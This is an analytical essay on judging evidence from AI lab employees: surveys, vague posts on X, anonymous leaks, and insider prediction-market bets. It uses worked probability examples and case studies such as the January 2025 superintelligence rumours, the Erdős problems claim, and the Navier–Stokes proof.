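In November 2026, Axios published a report about AI labs based on more than two dozen sources. The report's value as evidence depends on what those sources could have seen separately, not just on how many there were. Some may have tried an unreleased model on their own projects, while others only watched a company-wide demonstration or heard about it from colleagues. Readers usually can't tell these cases apart when sources are anonymous.

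Suppose 24 sources come equally from two labs, and their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a lab and 0.3 between labs, as in the earlier example. The variance of their average is

σ² [1 + 11 × 0.5 + 12 × 0.3] / 24 = 0.42σ²

so they provide the equivalent of about 2.4 independent forecasts. Reporters also find sources through other sources, which could raise the correlation, and employees who are alarmed or excited may be more willing to talk.

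The same sources can be much better evidence about events. If two dozen people separately reported seeing a model complete a certain piece of research, there would be little doubt that it did. But if they all then predict what AI will do in 2028, they may be extrapolating from the same event in the same way. A report with many sources can therefore be much stronger evidence of what a lab has built, or that its staff are worried, than of when transformative AI will arrive.

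### How to run a better staff survey

In its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR recommended letting employees give any percentage, or at least adding an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%. It also wanted neutral wording, more respondents, and a description of what access each person had to the model and how long they had it.

After its own survey, METR advised labs to define the central question carefully and to ask about the value of work instead of its speed. It also suggested asking managers or productivity researchers, who might judge employees' gains more accurately than the employees do. METR hopes to survey the same people again. Respondents expected AI to multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027, and a later survey could compare that forecast with what they report then. METR also proposed asking people what they would accept in exchange for giving up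 AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them, so that they have a reason to answer carefully.

Redwood Research wants companies to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and to say when a survey was low-effort. It also wants the institution's view and those of named individuals, such as Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, with each person using the same clear definition of uplift. Ideally, an outside organisation would run the surveys in the same way at several companies.

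METR asks for a larger sample, while Redwood Research would prefer employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and are interested in forecasting, even if they aren't representative. In the following example, getting the definition right matters more than sample size. Suppose a misunderstanding makes 130 employees' average answer twice the true value, while ten well-informed employees avoid it but are each typically off by a factor of two. If the ten make independent errors, their geometric mean is typically off by about 25%. If they have debated the subject with each other and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is typically off by about 67%, which is still less than the larger poll's 100%.

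These recommendations would make the answers more accurate, but they wouldn't show how independent the answers are. To find that out, the outside organisation could also ask employees which results they had seen for themselves, whose forecasts they had heard, and what they expected their colleagues to answer. It would need to include some questions whose outcomes will be known within a few months, and keep each person's answers from managers.

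## What staff posts and hints about unreleased models tell outsiders

Outsiders mostly hear from lab employees through posts on X, where employees choose what to say and when, unlike in a survey that asks everyone the same question. Many of these posts are *vagueposting*, or hinting at unreleased work without details that anyone could check. For instance, Atty Eleti, who works on voice at OpenAI, wrote that he was "so excited for what comes next" and asked users what they would want from a new "omni" model, one that handles text, images, audio and video together. His colleague Brandon McKinzie replied that such a model "sounds like a great idea". The Decoder's *OpenAI employees hint at a new omni model* took the posts as a sign that a successor to GPT-4o might be on its way. That may be right, but two people who were just curious about what users want could have written the same thing.

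### How a hint travels

Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums*, from August 2026, describes how a hint typically spreads. A leaker called "leo", with more than 34,000 followers, posts it. Kim Isenberg, who collects AI chatter under the name "Chubby" for more than 130,000 followers, passes it on. A writer, investor or chief executive then speculates based on Chubby's post, and other accounts discuss the speculation. By then a reader may have seen the hint from four people, only the first of whom had any contact with a source. Chubby's larger audience lets more people see the hint but doesn't make it more reliable.

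People add their own guesses as staff posts and hints spread. After one OpenAI employee posted about Codex, the company's coding agent, people began to speculate about when the Astra model would come out, and some tried numerology. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, theorised that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. After a couple of reposts, readers can't easily tell this theory from a leak.

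Some accounts do add evidence. Axios mentions Tibor Blaho, who finds unreleased features by reverse engineering. If he found a new model's name in an app's code in the same week that an employee hinted at the model, an outsider would have two separate reasons to expect a release, though neither would be much evidence of how good the model was.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker loses nothing by making it and can't be held to it. Cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. A researcher who tells a teammate that a training run looks good has no reason to mislead her. But an employee who owns shares and hopes to attract good colleagues may benefit from an excited public post whether or not the model is good.

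A *costly signal* is an action that leaves someone worse off if the belief behind it is false. For example, someone who buys 10,000 prediction-market contracts at 30 cents each, betting that a lab will release a model by Friday, presumably thinks the chance is above 30% and loses $3,000 if the model is late. Expense alone doesn't make an action a costly signal. Quitting a job costs a salary whether AI is two years away or twenty, so it shows that someone feels strongly but not necessarily which date they believe in.

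Some lab employees seem to have made bets like this. OpenAI fired one for using confidential information on prediction markets such as Polymarket, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI. Many were bets on release dates, including those of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its browser, 13 new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. The Information reported that four other accounts made more than $13,000 in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th, and GPT-5.2 came out on the 11th.

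If insiders placed these bets, the bets are much better evidence than a cheerful post. But 13 wallets may not be 13 independent forecasts, because one person can open them all or tell 12 friends. Unusual Whales identified suspicious trades by signs such as account age and bet size, which don't prove that an employee placed them, and OpenAI hasn't said what its former employee traded.

The bets are also poor evidence about timelines, because an employee can learn a launch date from a calendar without having any idea when AI will transform the economy. The largest known case has even less to do with AI progress. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged that a Google engineer, Michele Spagnuolo, made about $1.2 million by using confidential data to bet on Polymarket. One of the bets was on which person Google users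 had searched for most in 2025, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). His lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

Gizmodo reports that prediction markets at first indicated that they would welcome informed traders. But employers forbid such trades, so outsiders can't count on seeing them. Outsiders more often see a named employee take a risk by making a claim that others can check. If the claim is wrong, the employee looks foolish in front of people whose respect matters, whereas a vague post carries almost no such risk.

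### The superintelligence rumours of January 2025

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that it was testing o3, the successor to its first reasoning model, o1. In early January, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the company was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025. That month, the OpenAI researcher Stephen McAleer posted that he kind of missed doing AI research "back when we didn't know how to create superintelligence". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025), this suggested that OpenAI had at least found a clear path.

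Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, then offered a theory of what the staff had seen, which Willison (2025) was quoting on his blog by 16 January. Gwern argued that the main use of a model like o1 might be to produce training data, not to serve customers. When o1 reaches the right answer after many false starts, the company can remove the false starts and train the next model on what remains. The next model then solves harder problems and produces better data, and the cycle repeats. Employees who had watched the results climb from GPT-4o to o3 could reasonably be elated. Gwern wrote that perhaps they felt they had "broken out" and that o4 or o5 would be able to automate AI research.

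Gwern's comment was a guess about what OpenAI's staff believed, and he later added that he didn't think the company had AGI or was about to get it. Thane Ruthenis, who posted a step-by-step account of the episode on the AI Alignment Forum, noticed that people were sharing Gwern's suggestion that staff might feel close to superintelligence as news that they were close.

Anonymous accounts posing as OpenAI insiders said that a newly trained model had surprised and scared the company's researchers. After news came out about GPT-4b micro, a real OpenAI model for biology, they began to say that the secret breakthrough also concerned health and longevity. Eventually they promised superintelligence in "weeks, not years". Ruthenis found no proof that any of them worked at OpenAI. One account's backstory suggested that it got its information from another, so even a reader who believed both should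 have counted them as one source.

On Friday, 17 January, Noam Brown, a leading researcher on OpenAI's reasoning models, complained of "vague AI hype" on social media. He said there were good reasons for optimism, but that many research problems remained unsolved and OpenAI had not achieved superintelligence. The rumours continued over the weekend, and on Monday Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it," and told followers to cut their expectations by a factor of 100 (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*).

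These corrections deserved more weight than the rumours. Brown and Altman used their own names, and the first half of Altman's statement was a forecast that anyone could check within weeks. Both were also lowering expectations for their own company, although a chief executive can have reasons to do that before a launch.

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. Two days later it released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports. The full o3 followed in April. In July, an experimental model reached gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems. GPT-5 came out in August, and some people found it mediocre. Zvi Mowshowitz worried that it would give officials in Washington the false impression that progress had stalled. One of his readers replied that the impression was correct, because nothing in the past two years had matched the hype.

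The anonymous accounts were wrong. Gwern's explanation of the mood at OpenAI has held up much better, because reasoning models kept improving quickly and labs now use strong models internally before releasing them. But his most dramatic suggestion was too early. OpenAI never released a full o4 or an o5, and its target for an automated AI researcher is still more than a year away. McAleer's post can't be scored because it gave no date and may have been partly a joke.

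Ruthenis sensibly advised readers to undo any change they had made to their timelines because of the supposed leaks, but to keep the part of Gwern's argument that didn't depend on them. Ruthenis also leaned slightly towards the idea that OpenAI had orchestrated the affair, but there was little evidence for this beyond the timing, and impostors looking for attention are a simpler explanation.

### The Erdős claim of October 2025

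Nine months later, OpenAI staff made a claim that outsiders could check. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved problems from this list and made progress on 11 others. Several colleagues echoed him.

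Futurism reported that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". "Open" on his website meant only that he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions in papers others had already published. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing. According to The Decoder, the researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake. At least one of them, Sébastien Bubeck, had known what GPT-5 did but used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

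The colleagues who repeated Weil's claim added almost nothing to it. They had no separate evidence that the problems were unsolved, so one misunderstanding about a website made all their posts wrong. Still, the claim was more useful to outsiders than a vague hint like "big things coming", which nobody can correct. It named a number of problems on a public list, and the person who kept the list could correct the claim within days.

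Some outsiders then drew too strong a conclusion from the mistake. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the company's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". But less than three months after Weil's post, AI did solve an open Erdős problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, first repeated OpenAI's error when they announced a solution to Problem 333 on Christmas morning. Within hours, someone found that Erdős had settled it in 1977. By 4 January they had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier proof.

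In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly the same distance apart. Quanta Magazine calls it the first historically significant proof by an AI model. OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper in which nine mathematicians discussed whether it was correct and why it mattered, so readers didn't have to rely on the company's excitement.

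### Rumours before the Navier–Stokes proof

In September 2026, rumours came before a much larger advance. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on equations that describe moving fluids, with a lot of help from AI models. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, showing that solutions of the Euler equations can "blow up", meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Mathematicians saw this as a step towards settling the same question for the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

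News of the work leaked. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that on 1 September it heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been resolved. If those rumours came from Buckmaster and Alpöge's work, people had exaggerated a major result into two even bigger ones. OpenAI then set an unreleased model to work on all the open Millennium problems. Its agents resolved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first of them started, and another model checked the proof in Lean, a programming language.

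An outsider who believed on 1 September that AI was about to solve a Millennium Prize problem would have been right within a week, partly because OpenAI had heard the rumour and acted on it.

OpenAI's result is not a fully independent confirmation of Buckmaster and Alpöge's. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. Howlett (2026), in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that Bubeck denied using the pair's work and said OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem by quite different means. Both sides agree that OpenAI started its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing something. Two labs that announce related results in the same week may therefore be reacting to each other.

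AI has since solved many more open problems. The Straits Times' *'Breathtaking', 'devastating': Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released hundreds of papers on 6 October, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis that stunned leading mathematicians. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) count at least three results worthy of a Fields Medal. OpenAI staff who were excited about their models' mathematical ability in 2025 were right about where it was heading, even though the Erdős claim was false.

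Early figures can mislead even when the progress is real. Leech and colleagues point out that the October papers cover 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%, whereas OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%. Someone who applied the earlier rate to the new set would have expected about 1,800 results, though the two sets of problems may differ in difficulty.

### How far a post should move an outsider

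Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a lab has made a breakthrough, or odds of 1 to 9. An employee then posts excitedly about an internal demonstration. If such a post is three times as likely after a breakthrough as without one, it triples the odds. The table shows how further posts change the odds.

| What the outsider has seen | Odds of a breakthrough | Probability |
|---|---|---|
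| No posts yet | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| One post | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Ten posts about the same demonstration | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Posts about two separate demonstrations | 9 to 9 | 50% |
| Posts about ten separate demonstrations | 59,049 to 9 | 99.98% |

Ten posts about one demonstration leave the probability of a breakthrough at 25%, because staff impressed by the demonstration would all post about it whether or not there was a breakthrough behind it. Someone who treated the ten posts as independent, an error called correlation neglect, would be almost certain of a breakthrough.

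The factor of three may also be too high. In December 2024, Séb Krier posted a parody of how AI companies communicate, which Language Log's *More AI satire* reproduces. He described OpenAI's style as "underspecific hype-y 'big tings coming!!'" The joke works only if readers have seen many such posts. Suppose staff hint before 90% of breakthrough releases and 60% of ordinary ones. A hint then multiplies the odds by only 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the probability from 10% to 14%. Six independent hints of this kind would be needed to pass 50%.

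Gwern, writing about whether OpenAI was in decline, asked whether each day's news was more consistent with one account of the company or the other. The same test is right for hints about unreleased models. An excited post that fits a breakthrough very well is still weak evidence of one if it fits an ordinary product launch almost as well.

### Who posts and who stays silent

Staff who are excited about a model may post about it, but colleagues who found it about as good as expected probably won't, and employers restrict what both groups can say. Outsiders therefore see the most enthusiastic reactions that the company allows.

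This matters more at a large lab. Suppose 2,000 employees decide independently whether to post, and each has a 0.5% chance of hinting before an ordinary release and a 1.5% chance before a breakthrough. Any one employee's hint is still three times likelier after a breakthrough. But the outsider should expect about ten hints before an ordinary release and about 30 before a breakthrough. If exactly ten people post and 1,990 don't, the odds change by a factor of

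3¹⁰ × (0.985/0.995)¹⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

so the ten hints together are strong evidence *against* a breakthrough. The hints would begin to favour one only with the 19th post. The last row of the table avoids this problem by assuming that the outsider knows of ten impressive demonstrations and that no others fell flat.

Real employees don't decide independently whether to post, because one message from management can quiet all of them. Nobody should take that factor literally, but an outsider should still compare the number of excited posts with the usual number before a release, not with zero.

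Silence is harder to interpret. If staff hint before 90% of breakthroughs and 60% of ordinary releases, the absence of hints should lower the outsider's probability of a breakthrough from 10% to below 3%, a bigger change than a hint would cause. But if the company tells staff to keep especially quiet about important work, so that they hint before only 50% of breakthroughs, silence raises the probability slightly, to 12%, and a hint lowers it to about 8%. This is plausible, since OpenAI kept quiet about o1 for about ten months.

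Gwern thought that Anthropic's employees had much better message discipline than OpenAI's. If he was right, a quiet month on X is weaker evidence about Anthropic than about OpenAI. Ranking the two labs by how excited their staff sound would partly measure their communications policies.

### Questions to ask about a group of posts

When several employees seem to be hinting at the same thing, these questions help to work out what their posts are worth:

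- Who said it first, and did the others learn it from that person? Reposts and replies count as the original post.
- Do the posters really work at the lab? In January 2025, the most extreme claims came from accounts that had never shown they did.
- Has each person used the model on their own work, or did they all watch one demonstration?
- Does any post say something that could turn out to be false, such as a named problem, a test score or a date? If so, it's usually worth waiting a few days for someone like Thomas Bloom to check it.
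- What would the poster lose by being wrong?
- How often do staff at this company post like this before an ordinary release?
- Have other named employees disagreed? A correction from a colleague who would benefit from the hype deserves particular attention.
- Is the post about a launch, a research result or the arrival of transformative AI? Staff can know a launch date for certain and have seen a result themselves, but for transformative AI they have to forecast like everyone else.
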